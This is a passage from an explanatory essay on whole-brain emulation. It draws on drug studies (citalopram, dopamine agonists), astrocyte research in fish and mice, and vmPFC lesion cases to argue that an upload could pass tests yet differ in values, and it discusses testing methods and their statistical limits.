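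### Dopamine drugs and compulsive behaviour

Those experiments measured the effects of a single dose in small sums of money. Drugs for Parkinson's disease, taken for longer, have much larger effects in some people. The disease destroys cells that make dopamine, and dopamine agonists partly compensate by activating dopamine receptors directly. Some patients on these drugs develop impulse control disorders, in which they gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

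*Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Weintraub, Koester and Potenza, 2010) assessed 3,090 patients, using raters who did not know which drugs each patient took. Clinics in the United States and Canada selected the patients at random during scheduled visits, and a manufacturer supported the study, according to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*. MDedge gives the rates of impulse control disorders.

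| Current disorder | Taking an agonist | Not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 17% | 7% |
| Gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |

The odds of having any disorder were 2.72 times as high for patients on an agonist as for patients not taking one. The separate rates add up to more than 17 per cent, so some patients had more than one disorder. Because everyone in the comparison had Parkinson's disease, the disease alone can't explain the difference. But a survey at one point in time can't show what caused it, because doctors may prescribe agonists to patients who already differ from the others.

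Other evidence makes it likely that the drugs are responsible. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found signs of a disorder in 15.4 per cent of Luxembourg patients on agonists and 6.9 per cent of those not on them. Age at diagnosis made only a minor difference, and sex and other medication made none. Over two years, the disorders became more frequent in patients on agonists. In Spain, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders* found that the risk rose with the dose. Claassen, Kanoff and Wylie (2013), in *Dopamine Agonists and Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson’s Disease*, cite clinical reports that the behaviour goes away when patients stop or reduce the drug. Varandas Rodrigues and Pereira (2026), in *Impulse control disorder in Parkinson’s disease*, review the literature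 up to 2024 and still describe a high incidence among patients on agonists.

These surveys counted disorders, so they give less evidence than Crockett and colleagues' experiments about what stayed the same. The disorders do not seem to require a general loss of mental ability, since Marín-Lahoz, Pagonabarraga and colleagues (2018), in *Parkinson's Disease*, studied them in a group that excluded anyone with dementia. But in the Spanish study, patients with a disorder or compulsive behaviour also had more depression and a poorer quality of life. They were more likely to have had a previous impulse control disorder, or an impulsive personality before they became ill.

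Most patients on agonists had none of the four disorders. If an upload's dopamine were wrong in a similar way, its makers could not predict the result from the size of the error alone. They would also have to know what the original person was prone to, and the error might bring out a tendency the person had never shown.

### What the drug studies imply for uploads

A person on citalopram can hold a conversation, feel pain normally and make decisions at the usual speed while giving much more weight to avoiding harm. An upload with a somewhat wrong serotonin level might do the same. Its choices would still be recognisably human, because it would be weighing the same considerations differently. But an upload with recognisably human choices could still be unsuitable for some jobs. For example, a hospital would not want an upload that gambled compulsively to manage its budget.

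It is also not obvious which changes are improvements. A doctor who gave more weight to avoiding harm might seem more moral, but she might also refuse risky operations that her patients need. *NORMAL HUMAN VARIATION* describes a dispute over the 2010 experiment. In that dispute, the philosopher John Harris, who generally favours human enhancement, uses the experiment to argue against using drugs to improve people's moral behaviour. Someone who thinks the doctor should save the most lives could regard extra serotonin as a fault.

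The comparison with drugs is imperfect. Citalopram prolongs the action of serotonin that the brain has released at its own times and places, and the experiments that lowered serotonin did so only modestly. Nobody has tested a person with no serotonin signalling at all, and an upload that lacked it might break, as the silent and seizing models of the fly's compass did. Its makers would notice, and would probably add a serotonin term and adjust it until the upload talked and reasoned sensibly. But people can talk and reason sensibly at a range of serotonin levels, and in Crockett and colleagues' experiment that range included levels at which they priced a stranger's pain at 44p and at 73p.

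### Variation from day to day

A defender of uploads could reply that people's neuromodulators vary with sleep, meals, illness and good or bad news, and that people still recognize themselves. Even in the worm, the same neuron's effect on another varied from trial to trial and sometimes changed sign. If the doctor is more cautious on some days than on others, an upload whose serotonin matched one of her cautious days would only make choices that she sometimes makes.

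This is a good argument that an upload need not have exactly the right level. The definition of a match already allows for this, since the doctor's noise floor includes her good and bad days. The argument is weaker if the level is always wrong in the same direction. Suppose she chooses the man over the mother with probability 0.97 on calm days and 0.7 on bad ones, and three days in four are calm, so her average is about 0.9. An upload always at her bad-day level chooses the man with probability 0.7. D is 0.2, which is within the limit of 0.23 for this case, so the upload passes. But in 1,000 such cases it would give the man the ventilator about 700 times, while she would do so about 900 times.

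A person may not notice that her values have changed, which also weakens the claim that people don't become strangers to themselves. The volunteers who took citalopram could not tell it from a placebo. An upload whose values had changed could likewise sincerely report that it felt like itself, and its colleagues might agree after talking to it. Some changes in neuromodulation do make people act out of character. Claassen and colleagues, for example, describe the behaviour of patients on agonists as excessive, disruptive and "atypical".

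### A wrong level and a wrong response

Much of the daily variation in a neuromodulator is a response to events. An upload can have the right level on an ordinary day and still respond wrongly when something happens, so its makers have to get the two right separately. As before, the doctor approves an operation if 2 × gain − w × harm is positive, but suppose that her weight on harm is now

w = 1 + b + r × e^(−t/T),

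where b is the ordinary level of some neuromodulator, r is how much a patient's death raises it, t is the time since the death and T is how long the rise takes to fade. For the doctor, b is 0.6, r is 0.8 and T is two hours. Upload G has an ordinary level of 0.9 but is otherwise correct. Upload H has the right level and the right initial rise, but in H the rise fades with a T of 20 minutes. The table shows w and the decision about an operation with a gain of 3.5 and a harm of 4.

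| | Ordinary day | 5 minutes after a death | 1 hour after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 1.60, approves | 2.37, refuses | 2.09, refuses |
| Upload G | 1.90, refuses | 2.67, refuses | 2.39, refuses |
| Upload H | 1.60, approves | 2.22, refuses | 1.64, approves |

Testers could catch G on an ordinary day and correct it by subtracting 0.3 from b, because its only error is a constant. H passes on an ordinary day and also just after the death, when a careful tester would be most likely to check. It fails an hour later, when the doctor is still shaken but H has recovered. Changing H's ordinary level wouldn't fix this, because that level is already right.

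The drugs affect these two quantities differently. Citalopram blocks the removal of serotonin, so each release has a larger effect, and the drug should change the response to events as well as the average level. A dopamine agonist activates receptors whether or not the patient's own cells are releasing dopamine. If a gambler's dopamine would normally fall after a loss, the drug may hide part of that fall, which could be one reason some patients keep betting. An emulation that held dopamine constant at the correct average would have a similar fault, because its dopamine would not fall after a loss.

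A complete connectome should help an emulation reproduce the response, because it shows which cells excite the neurons that release serotonin or dopamine. If the emulation runs those neurons correctly, they may fire at the right moments after a patient dies. To reproduce their effect on the rest of the brain, the emulation must also model the chemistry, including how much each spike releases, which cells have receptors, and how quickly proteins like the one citalopram blocks clear the chemical away. Noradrenaline also acts partly through astrocytes, which a neuron-only model leaves out.

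## Glia and slow chemistry inside cells

Wahis and Holt (2021) point out in *Astrocytes, Noradrenaline, α1-Adrenoreceptors, and Neuromodulation* that in most studies of noradrenaline, researchers have assumed that it acts directly on neurons, although astrocytes respond to it too. In May 2025 *Science* published three papers, on flies, fish and mice, in which important effects of noradrenaline or its insect equivalents depended on astrocytes. If human brains work the same way, an upload containing only neurons could release the right amount of noradrenaline at the right moment and still behave wrongly.

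### What astrocytes do at synapses

Calcium rises in an activated astrocyte, either in one small part or throughout the cell. Each astrocyte fills its own territory with fine branches and influences about 100,000 synapses there, according to Lefton, Wu and colleagues (2024) in *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses*.

Some of this influence is almost as fast as the synapse. *ASTROGLIA* describes how astrocytes absorb the neurotransmitter glutamate within milliseconds of its release. They then convert it to another molecule and pass that back to the neuron for reuse. Other effects take seconds or minutes. An active astrocyte can release ATP, which cells also use as fuel. Enzymes outside the cell turn the ATP into adenosine, which binds to receptors on nearby neurons and often makes them less active. Caffeine works mainly by blocking these receptors.

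### How a zebrafish gives up

A larval zebrafish swims in the direction the scenery is moving, which helps it hold its position. Researchers can hold the fish in gel with its tail free and project moving stripes below it. Normally each flick of the tail shifts the stripes as if the fish had swum forward. In the futile condition, the stripes keep drifting no matter what the tail does. The fish struggles harder for a while, then stops swimming for tens of seconds.

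In 2019 Yu Mu, Misha Ahrens and colleagues found that glia cause fish to stop swimming after repeated failed attempts. Failed swims activate noradrenaline neurons in the hindbrain, and the noradrenaline raises calcium in radial astroglia, fish cells similar to mammalian astrocytes. The calcium builds up as evidence of failure accumulates and eventually activates a group of inhibitory neurons that suppress swimming. The rise in calcium was necessary and sufficient for the fish to give up.

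Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, worked out how the glia affect the neurons. Using fluorescent sensors, they saw that during futile swimming, ATP around the glia rose just after the calcium, and then adenosine rose. Activating the glia released ATP even when a drug had silenced the neurons. When the researchers used a flash of ultraviolet light to release extra ATP in freely swimming fish, the fish started struggling at the usual time but gave up sooner. By contrast, fish given caffeine struggled as often as before but spent less time passive.

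Drugs like caffeine reach many kinds of cell, so the team also bred fish in which only the astroglia made a protein that pumps calcium out. Those fish stayed passive for less time but otherwise behaved much like their siblings.

The initial struggle depended on a different pathway, since it weakened when the researchers blocked beta noradrenaline receptors but not when they blocked the alpha-1 receptors that activate the glia. A model of the fish that left out glia might therefore respond to futility with the right burst of effort but then fail to stop, and a test that ended during the struggle would miss this fault.

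The point at which a fish gives up can also change. Some of the same researchers have reported that ketamine causes lasting changes in this circuit of noradrenaline neurons and glia, and that the changes make animals persevere. Two fish with identical wiring could therefore give up at different times because of what happened to them earlier.

### Noradrenaline in mice and flies

Lefton and colleagues looked for the same chemistry in slices of mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory, where noradrenaline weakens synapses. Deleting the relevant receptor from neurons didn't change this, but when they deleted it from astrocytes, noradrenaline had no effect on the synapses. They also used light to make noradrenaline fibres fire once a second. The synapses weakened within 20 seconds and recovered within two minutes of the light going off.

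The most informative experiment for emulation used a protein that reduced the astrocytes' calcium response to noradrenaline by 75 per cent. Before the researchers added noradrenaline, the synapses had normal strength and released neurotransmitter normally. When they added it, it had only about a fifth of its usual effect. Someone who recorded those synapses only without noradrenaline would have concluded that the astrocytes were healthy or that they didn't matter. The researchers used brain slices, so the result doesn't show how much the effect matters in a living mouse.

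Guttenplan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) report in *GPCR signaling gates astrocyte responsiveness to neurotransmitters and control of neuronal activity* that a noradrenaline-like signal in flies controls whether astrocytes can respond to other neurotransmitters. Science News' *‘Silent’ cells play a surprising role in how brains work* identifies the signal as tyramine, which acts as an alerting chemical. Astrocytes in the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord respond to dopamine only when tyramine is present. A modeller with data only from calm flies would reasonably leave out the dopamine response.

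In the fish, neurons detect the failure and other neurons stop the tail, but between those steps glia keep the running total of failures, which a connectome doesn't contain. Quanta Magazine's *Once thought to support neurons astrocytes turn out to be in charge* (2026) describes astrocytes as supervisors, which is a little strong here.

### Astrocytes and memory

Astrocytes also support memory by feeding neurons. The review *Emerging roles of astrocytes in hippocampal circuitry and behavior* reports that when noradrenaline reaches the hippocampus, astrocytes release lactate, which helps neurons while a memory is forming. An emulation doesn't need to feed its neurons, so its makers could leave this out if they still reproduced how a lactate shortage would have affected what the original person remembered.

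In 2024, a team at Baylor College of Medicine reported in *Nature* that learning activates a subset of astrocytes in the mouse hippocampus, close to the neurons that take part in the memory. Reactivating those astrocytes later was enough to prompt recall, and deleting the gene for the protein NFIA from them suppressed recall. If human astrocytes do something similar, an upload that reproduced every synapse storing the doctor's memories of her patients, but not the role of her astrocytes, might recall different patients than she would when deciding about the ventilator.

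### Information kept in the nucleus

NFIA controls the activity of other genes. Some researchers think that when an animal learns, its neurons store much of the information by changing which of their genes are active. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* names Sam Gershman, David Glanzman and Randy Gallistel as proponents of this idea. These changes in gene activity happen in the cell nucleus, far from most of the cell's synapses.

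The case that memories are stored inside cells starts from the fact that synapses and their proteins are constantly replaced, while some memories last for decades. Chemical marks on DNA can last much longer than those proteins. In 2018 Glanzman's laboratory gave sea slugs electric shocks, extracted their RNA (the molecule that cells copy from active genes), and injected it into slugs that had not been shocked. The recipients then stayed withdrawn longer after a touch, as shocked slugs do.

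Most neuroscientists are unconvinced that people remember this way, judging by the 2024 survey described earlier. The slugs had become generally jumpy, and a change that made many neurons more excitable could explain that without the RNA carrying any particular memory. A memory of one patient seems to require particular synapses to be strong, and it isn't clear how a nucleus could store information about thousands of them.

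Byrnes agrees with the majority that storage in the nucleus isn't the main mechanism of human learning, but he rejects the claim that an emulation can therefore ignore it. This is reasonable, because a small contribution can still matter. Suppose a hard year has altered gene activity in some of the doctor's neurons so that they make more of a certain ion channel. A scan that measured membrane proteins would record the extra channels, and her upload would behave correctly on the first day without any model of the nucleus. But if the altered gene activity also makes those neurons respond more strongly to the next hard year, the scan would miss that, and the upload would change less than she would.

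Laboratories can measure gene activity in small samples of sliced human brain, though Byrnes isn't sure that anyone can. Nobody has measured it across a whole human brain and mapped that brain's wiring too.

He also mentions a slow process in glia. Astrocytes in the suprachiasmatic nucleus, the part of the hypothalamus that keeps daily time, turn their clock genes on and off in a daily rhythm and influence when an animal is active. An upload of the doctor without this rhythm might judge a case at four in the morning the way the doctor would at noon. The upload's makers could add a 24-hour timer, which would work until she moved to night shifts. Then they would need to know how light and activity reset her clock.

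### Whether an emulation needs glia

Davidad gave glia about a 30 per cent chance of being an obstacle. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, he also called it "very plausible" that researchers would need to learn something about glial dynamics to get a working human mind.

Sandberg thinks glia may do a sizeable amount of computation, but slowly, so they might need "lots of memory, but less compute". If a computer updates a neuron's voltage 10,000 times a second and an astrocyte's calcium ten times a second, the calcium takes a thousandth of the computing but just as much storage. The storage matters because Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory and the speed of communication between processors, rather than raw processing power, now limit simulations of mammal-sized brains. Sandberg worries more that researchers have studied glia so little, and he suggests characterising them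 as completely as possible as an early goal.

Another suggestion in the dialogue is to leave glia out and represent their effects through the neurons' membrane proteins. The participant who suggested this wasn't sure the proteins could capture all of those effects. They were also unsure it would take less computation than modelling the glia, since the proteins might then have to be modelled very accurately.

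Whether this works depends on what determines the state of the glia. Let a neuron's firing rate be

r = f(x, a),

where x is its input from other neurons and a is the state of the astrocytes around it. If a always stays near one value, a₀, the modeller can use f(x, a₀), and the astrocytes disappear into the neuron's ordinary parameters. Fast glutamate uptake is probably close to this most of the time. Anyone who measures how long a synaptic signal lasts in living tissue has already included the astrocytes that cut it short.

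If *a* changes but is determined by the recent activity of neurons in the model, the modeller can calculate it from that activity. This also works, but the model then still contains the astrocyte's equation. The model may not be smaller either, because one astrocyte affects about 100,000 synapses, and giving each synapse its own copy of *a* would take far more memory than keeping the astrocyte.

The trouble comes when a modeller who doesn't know the equation fits a substitute that looks right in the tested range.

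### Giving up on a patient

Suppose the doctor is trying to restart a patient's heart, in rounds two minutes apart, and suppose that an astrocyte signal like the zebrafish's helps determine when she stops. After each failed round the signal becomes

A_new = k × A_old + s,

where k is the fraction left from the previous round and s is what the failure adds, which depends on how much noradrenaline it releases. She stops when A reaches 3.3. Ordinarily k is 0.8 and s is 1, so A goes 1, 1.8, 2.44, 2.95, 3.36, and she stops after five rounds.

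The upload has no astrocytes. Its makers have watched recordings of the original person at work, and they adjust the neurons that end an effort so that those neurons fire after five failures in a row.

| Situation | Doctor stops after | Upload stops after |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds two minutes apart, usual noradrenaline | 5 rounds | 5 rounds |
| Rounds two minutes apart, twice the noradrenaline | 2 rounds | 5 rounds |
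| Rounds four minutes apart, usual noradrenaline | She doesn't stop | 5 rounds |

In the last row, more of the signal fades between rounds (k is 0.64), so A never exceeds about 2.8. In the second row, A reaches 3.6 after two rounds. The upload was fitted to the cases in the first row. Those cases fit a count of failures and a signal that builds up and fades equally well.

The figures are made up, and a real doctor would also follow guidelines and listen to colleagues. But the upload could care about patients as much as the doctor does and still give up on some she would have kept trying to save. It could also keep trying longer than she would when frightened. Patients' families would notice the difference, whether it is one of values or only of stamina.

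As with the doctor's missing stress term, if the makers had used a model of the right form, they could have estimated k and s from a few varied cases, and the upload would have matched the original in all three rows.

### What nobody knows about people

Nobody knows whether astrocytes affect when a person gives up. *Potential and Realized Impact of Astroglia Ca2+ Dynamics on Circuit Function* describes the most convincing kind of evidence, in which researchers watch glial calcium in an awake animal, delete a gene from the glia alone, and see the behaviour change. Researchers can't do this to people, but many people take drugs that act on the same chemistry, including caffeine and prazosin, a blood-pressure medicine that Chen and colleagues used to block alpha-1 receptors. These drugs also reach neurons and blood vessels, so if a person persisted longer after taking one, we would learn little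 about astrocytes.

The best reason to expect something similar in people is that the same chain, from noradrenaline to astrocytes to ATP to adenosine, appears in fish and mice, and parts of it appear in flies. Chen and colleagues suggest that this chain may be a basic unit of brain computation, though they note that the behavioural importance of ATP from astrocytes is still controversial in many settings.

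The chain doesn't always end the same way. In the zebrafish, adenosine excites neurons that suppress swimming, and blocking A2B receptors made fish give up less, while blocking A1 receptors did not. In the mouse hippocampus, adenosine makes synapses release less neurotransmitter. Blocking A1 receptors abolished this effect, and blocking A2B receptors made no difference.

The last step differs between the fish and the mouse, which complicates any plan to learn the rules in small animals and apply them to a human scan. As davidad points out, the glia are in the volume that technicians have to scan anyway, so the data could include the receptors on the doctor's astrocytes and on the neurons around them. But the makers of her emulation would still need to know what those receptors do to her when effort fails.

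## Testing an upload for differences in values

An upload with a faulty stress response might still seem like the original person in conversation. Neurologists have seen something comparable in patients whose brain damage left their test scores intact but badly impaired their decisions.

### Patients who passed the tests

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described an accountant they called EVR. Surgeons had removed a tumour from beneath his frontal lobes, along with tissue from the left and right ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Before the operation he had a steady job and a stable marriage. Afterwards he lost his savings in a business venture that others had warned him against, lost several jobs and divorced twice. Choosing a restaurant could take him hours. Yet he scored well above average on intelligence tests and passed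 the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people work out a rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes.

EVR still seemed to know how people are supposed to behave. In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Damasio asked him to think of ways out of awkward social situations, predict the consequences of actions, plan the steps towards a social goal and pick the most likely ending for a cartoon story. He did at least as well as people without brain damage. They also gave him a standard interview on moral dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and his moral reasoning was at a normal adult level or better.

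EVR could still work out what someone ought to do, but he managed his own life badly. One difference is that in the tasks he was given a situation and answered once, whereas a business partnership goes on for months and nobody lists the options. A tester who spent an afternoon interviewing an upload with a similar fault would probably approve it.

Some patients with damage to the same region do give unusual answers, but only to certain questions. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* describes a 2007 study of six such patients by Michael Koenigs and colleagues. The patients endorsed sacrificing one person to save several more often than comparison participants did when the dilemma was personal and difficult, such as whether to push a large man off a footbridge. According to the review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex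 Damage*, patients with this damage typically answer normally on other dilemmas, including whether to cheat on taxes. They differ when they would have to cause serious bodily harm themselves. In those cases they decide faster than other people and show less of the sweating that accompanies emotion.

*Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists studies that found the same shift after frontal head injuries and in a form of dementia that affects the frontal lobes, so the evidence for it isn't limited to six people. EVR could still do well on a moral interview because it grades the reasons people give, and someone can argue skilfully for or against stealing the drug. A test of an upload's values therefore has to record what the upload chooses as well as how well it argues.

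Even the direction of the change depends on the task. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that when the patients with vmPFC damage played the ultimatum game for money, they rejected more unfair offers than other people did. Someone who had seen only their footbridge answers might have expected them to be more calculating and accept more offers. The review adds that the dilemmas were hypothetical, so nobody knows what the patients would have done in a real situation.

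Damage to other brain regions can shift the answers in the opposite direction. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with damage to both hippocampi approved of sacrificing one person less often than comparison participants did, and showed more emotional arousal. The hippocampus is best known for its role in memory, so a fault that an upload's makers had classified as a memory problem could also alter its moral choices. Testers would therefore need to run the dilemmas whichever part of the scan had gone wrong.

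### Batteries and scales

*Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes a broad battery of tests for emulations. Some would check the network's activity, including how often neurons fire, how their spikes are spaced and whether groups fire in synchrony. These tests can expose faults in the software as well as in the biological model. For example, if the program advances time in steps that are too long, the model's neurons synchronise when they shouldn't, and the effect fades as the steps get shorter.

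Other tests would cover general abilities such as planning, language and working memory, as well as social understanding. Tests specific to the original person would check her memories and professional skills. The upload should match her strengths and weaknesses, so an upload of someone with dyslexia should also have trouble reading.

Linssen and Koene's examples include the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which EVR passed. They call even a comprehensive battery of tests "necessary, but not sufficient". They recommend checking each test's reliability, for instance by comparing results from its two halves. But a reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. The patients' results suggest adding choices about causing harm in person, choices with real consequences, and some work that lasts for weeks without anyone setting the questions.

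Zanichelli and colleagues offer a set of scales instead. One table rates what an emulation does in four respects, with four levels for each.

| Level | Behaviour | Personality | Familiar and new situations | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | None | None | No behaviour | None |
| Second | Simple responses to stimuli | Basic traits | Limited behaviour in familiar situations | Seconds |
| Third | Simple feedback between neural systems | Scattered traits | Full behaviour in familiar situations | Days |
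| Highest | Complex behaviour | Complete profile | Behaviour in new situations too | Years |

The table usefully separates personality from behaviour in new situations. An upload of the doctor could reach the highest level for personality, because everyone who knew her recognised her in it, but only the third level for new situations. To award the highest level there, testers would need to know what she would have done, and nobody can ask her after a destructive scan.

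Another table in the same survey rates how a model represents the brain. The survey uses it to define a "minimal brain emulation", the least a model needs to count as an emulation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the survey's online summary (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), lists the requirements as approximately all the neurons, an accurate map of the synapses, a diversity of cell types, at least point neurons (the single-voltage kind in the fly model) and a time resolution fine enough for spikes. Detailed neurons with many compartments rank higher than point neurons but aren't required.

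The survey has separate scales for plasticity and neuromodulation but requires neither, so a model with frozen synapses and no serotonin could qualify. A model that behaved nothing like its original could also qualify, because the survey treats accuracy as a separate question. The survey counts a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 per cent of the neurons, while the online summary sets the threshold at 95 per cent of both the neurons and the brain's volume. Under the 90 per cent rule, a model could probably leave out all the tissue EVR lost.

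### What a thousand matching answers prove

Suppose that before her scan the doctor judged thousands of cases, and the testers held back 1,000 of them, chosen at random. The upload agrees with her on every one. If it would disagree with her on a fraction p of such cases, the chance of 1,000 agreements in a row is

(1 − p)^1000.

The chance of no mismatch in 1,000 tests falls to 5 per cent when the mismatch rate p is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.003. So if 1,000 tests produce no mismatch, the 95 per cent upper bound on the mismatch rate is about 0.3 per cent. For any large number of tests n without a mismatch, the bound is roughly 3/n, so halving it takes twice as many tests.

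The bound applies only to situations drawn from the same source as the test cases. If 20 of the 1,000 cases were emergencies, the bound for emergencies alone is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14 per cent. If the source contains no emergencies, an upload that gets every emergency wrong could still have a perfect score, however many cases were tested.

A perfect score is also a little suspicious. Even on questions where the doctor gives her usual answer 99 per cent of the time, an exact copy would disagree with her recorded answers on about 20 cases in 1,000, and would have about two chances in a billion of matching all 1,000. A perfect score therefore suggests that the testers used very easy cases, which are the least likely to reveal a difference in values.

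Testers learn more from harder cases if they count mismatches rather than treating each one as a failure. Suppose they use 1,000 different cases, each as hard for the doctor as the one with the mother and the childless man, in which she makes her usual choice 90 per cent of the time.

| Upload makes her usual choice | Expected mismatches in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent of the time, as she does | 180 |
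| 80 per cent of the time | 260 |
| Every time | 100 |

An exact copy's count would vary by chance and would usually be within about 25 of 180, so 260 would stand out. But the rigid upload in the last row agrees with the doctor more often than an exact copy would, so testers who ranked uploads by agreement would choose it even though it has lost her hesitation.

### Sandberg's warning about fitting

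The 0.3 per cent bound also assumes that the makers used the 1,000 cases only once. Suppose they build 200 versions of the upload, each of which would disagree with the doctor on 0.5 per cent of all such cases, and test them on the same 1,000. Each version has a 0.7 per cent chance of a perfect score. If the versions make their mistakes on different cases, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 74 per cent. That version is no better than the others, but the makers would have to test it on new cases to find out, and the doctor left a limited number of answers.

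In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Sandberg worries that a good fit can hide a bad model, and he describes how this might happen in an emulation project. When the simulation disagrees with the data, the team looks for mistakes in the simulator, then in the scan, then in the biological recordings. They consider that the model lacks some part of the biology only when nothing else works. Adjusting parameters is easier than finding the missing part, so the team may adjust them until a wrong model fits. Sandberg thinks AI assistants could speed up the checks, but that working out what is missing would stay hard. He wants data that can settle which explanation is right, since a good fit can't.

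Sandberg also suggests a rehearsal, which the dialogue calls the neural pretty printer. Researchers would start with an artificial network whose computation they knew, translate it into realistic model neurons, fold those into a three-dimensional "brain", and simulate scanning it. Another team would then try to reconstruct the original network from the scan. Unlike the makers of a human upload, this team could compare its reconstruction with the original's behavior in any situation, including ones it had never tried. But the participants see a limit to the method. The fake brain's designers don't know everything about real brains, so a chemical that nobody knows about will be missing from both the fake brain and the reconstruction.

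### Looking at activity as well as answers

Testers who have recordings of the original person's brain activity can compare the upload with those as well as with her choices. They would set some recordings aside before fitting the model, then check whether the finished model predicts them. Neuroscientists now have standard benchmarks of this kind. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, these test how well a model predicts future activity from past recordings and the wiring. Davidad would begin with organoids, small pieces of nerve tissue grown from human cells. Researchers could film a living organoid's activity, slice and scan the organoid, and try to reproduce the activity from the scan.

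If the upload's neurons responded to fifty unfamiliar cases as the doctor's had, that would be better evidence of shared values than fifty matching verdicts. Many incorrect computations can produce the same yes-or-no verdict, but it is much harder for one to reproduce the activity of thousands of cells.

This method could miss differences in values, though. Because of degeneracy, two neurons can have identical activity in ordinary conditions but differ in an emergency. Recordings from a person would cover a tiny fraction of her neurons, perhaps none of them in the region that EVR lost. And since small differences between two chaotic systems grow, testers could not expect the same spikes at the same moments. They would compare averages and correlations instead, and Linssen and Koene acknowledge that it isn't clear what score is good enough. Nobody knows how much the firing rates in a brain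 can change before the person makes different choices.

### Disturbing both brains in the same way

Zanichelli and colleagues want evaluations of emulations to include responses to controlled perturbations. Researchers would change something in an animal, make the corresponding change in its emulation and compare the responses. In animals they can switch single neurons on and off. With a person they would have to use milder methods and record the responses before the scan.

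The doctor could, for example, take citalopram on some days and a placebo on others without knowing which, and face the same choices between money and shocks to a stranger as Crockett and colleagues' volunteers. Suppose that on the placebo she would pay 44p to spare the stranger one shock, and on the drug 73p, like the averages in that experiment. After the scan, the makers would slow the removal of serotonin in the upload, as citalopram does in the brain, and see whether the amount it would pay rose as much. An upload that had a constant in place of serotonin, and was fitted to pay the right amount on ordinary days, would fail the test because it would have no serotonin removal to slow.

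One person's response to a drug is hard to measure precisely, so the original person would need many sessions, and the upload's makers would have to know how strongly her dose affected her brain. A drug also tests only a chemical that somebody thought to include. Keeping her awake for a night is a cruder test but covers more, because it disturbs many chemicals at once, including any the makers overlooked. The upload would have to go through the same sleepless night, and its choices the next morning would depend on how well it reproduced the slow chemical changes of those hours.

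Stress works in the same way in the earlier example, where the doctor approves an operation if 2 × gain − harm × (1 + 3 × stress) is positive. Her switching point, the ratio of harm to gain at which she stops approving, is the useful quantity to record. Testers could find it with about a dozen well-chosen operations. The table compares her with two of the uploads described earlier, one that ignores stress and one that gives harm a constant weight of 1.6, which its makers fitted on an ordinary ward.

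| Stress | Doctor | Upload without stress | Upload with constant weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.25 |

Recording her at stress levels of 0 and 0.5 would be enough to show that both uploads differ from her. It wouldn't directly test whether an upload matches her at a stress level of 1, and it would be unethical to put her under that much stress for a test. The makers would still have to extrapolate to that level, but from a model that had already correctly predicted the effect of one change in her stress.

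Changes over months are even harder to test. Testers could record how the doctor's judgement shifted over a difficult winter before the scan, but the upload would already contain the effects of that winter. They would have to put the upload through a different winter of about the same difficulty and check whether its judgement shifted by a similar amount, without knowing how the doctor would have reacted to the second winter.

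### Two emulations of the same brain

Some comparisons don't need the original person. From one scan, makers could build an emulation with spiking neurons and fixed chemistry and another that also tracks neuromodulators, put both in the same situations, and see where their choices differ. Linssen and Koene describe a similar method already used on single neurons, in which researchers simplify a detailed model of a cell by merging its compartments and measure how far its responses move from those of the most detailed version. They recommend comparing whole emulations that differ in settings such as the time step, since these are easy to run side by side.

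Testers could search millions of situations, including a hospital fire or an offer to copy the upload a thousand times, because the tests wouldn't tire or endanger a living person. But the two emulations could agree with each other and still both differ from the doctor. Suppose the coarse upload ignores stress, and the finer one includes it but gives it a weight of 2, while the doctor gives it a weight of 3. The table shows their scores at full stress.

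| Operation | Coarse upload | Finer upload | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 3, harm 2.5 | 3.5, approves | −1.5, refuses | −4, refuses |
| Gain 4, harm 2.5 | 5.5, approves | 0.5, approves | −2, refuses |

Comparing the two uploads reveals the problem in the first operation but not in the second, where both are wrong. If both had left out stress, they would have agreed in every case. Two emulations built from the same scan both lack whatever the scan failed to record. If their makers fitted them to the same answers, both also lack whatever those answers didn't cover.

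The comparison is still worth making, and it partly answers Sandberg. Differences between the emulations at least show where the added detail matters. From the first row, the makers would learn that stress affects decisions about operations, and they could go back to the doctor's recordings, or to experiments on other people, to measure its effect properly. They could also use the flexibility that worries him. If fifty versions with different fitted parameters all match the data, the makers could keep all fifty and treat any case on which they disagree as unsettled by the data. The upload could then decline to decide and refer the case to a person.

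This takes fifty times the computing, perhaps more. Linssen and Koene point out that there is no consensus on an upload's moral status. If emulations can suffer, a search through millions of frightening situations would make millions of them suffer. Linssen and Koene also warn that low-fidelity emulations might develop mental disorders that don't exist in nature, so the coarse versions might suffer most.

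### Trials in animals

Researchers could record an animal's behaviour in every condition they cared about, then test its emulation against that record. As one participant in the dialogue observes, an organoid doesn't do anything, so its emulation can only match patterns of activity. But a worm can learn where to forage, and researchers could check whether its upload remembers.

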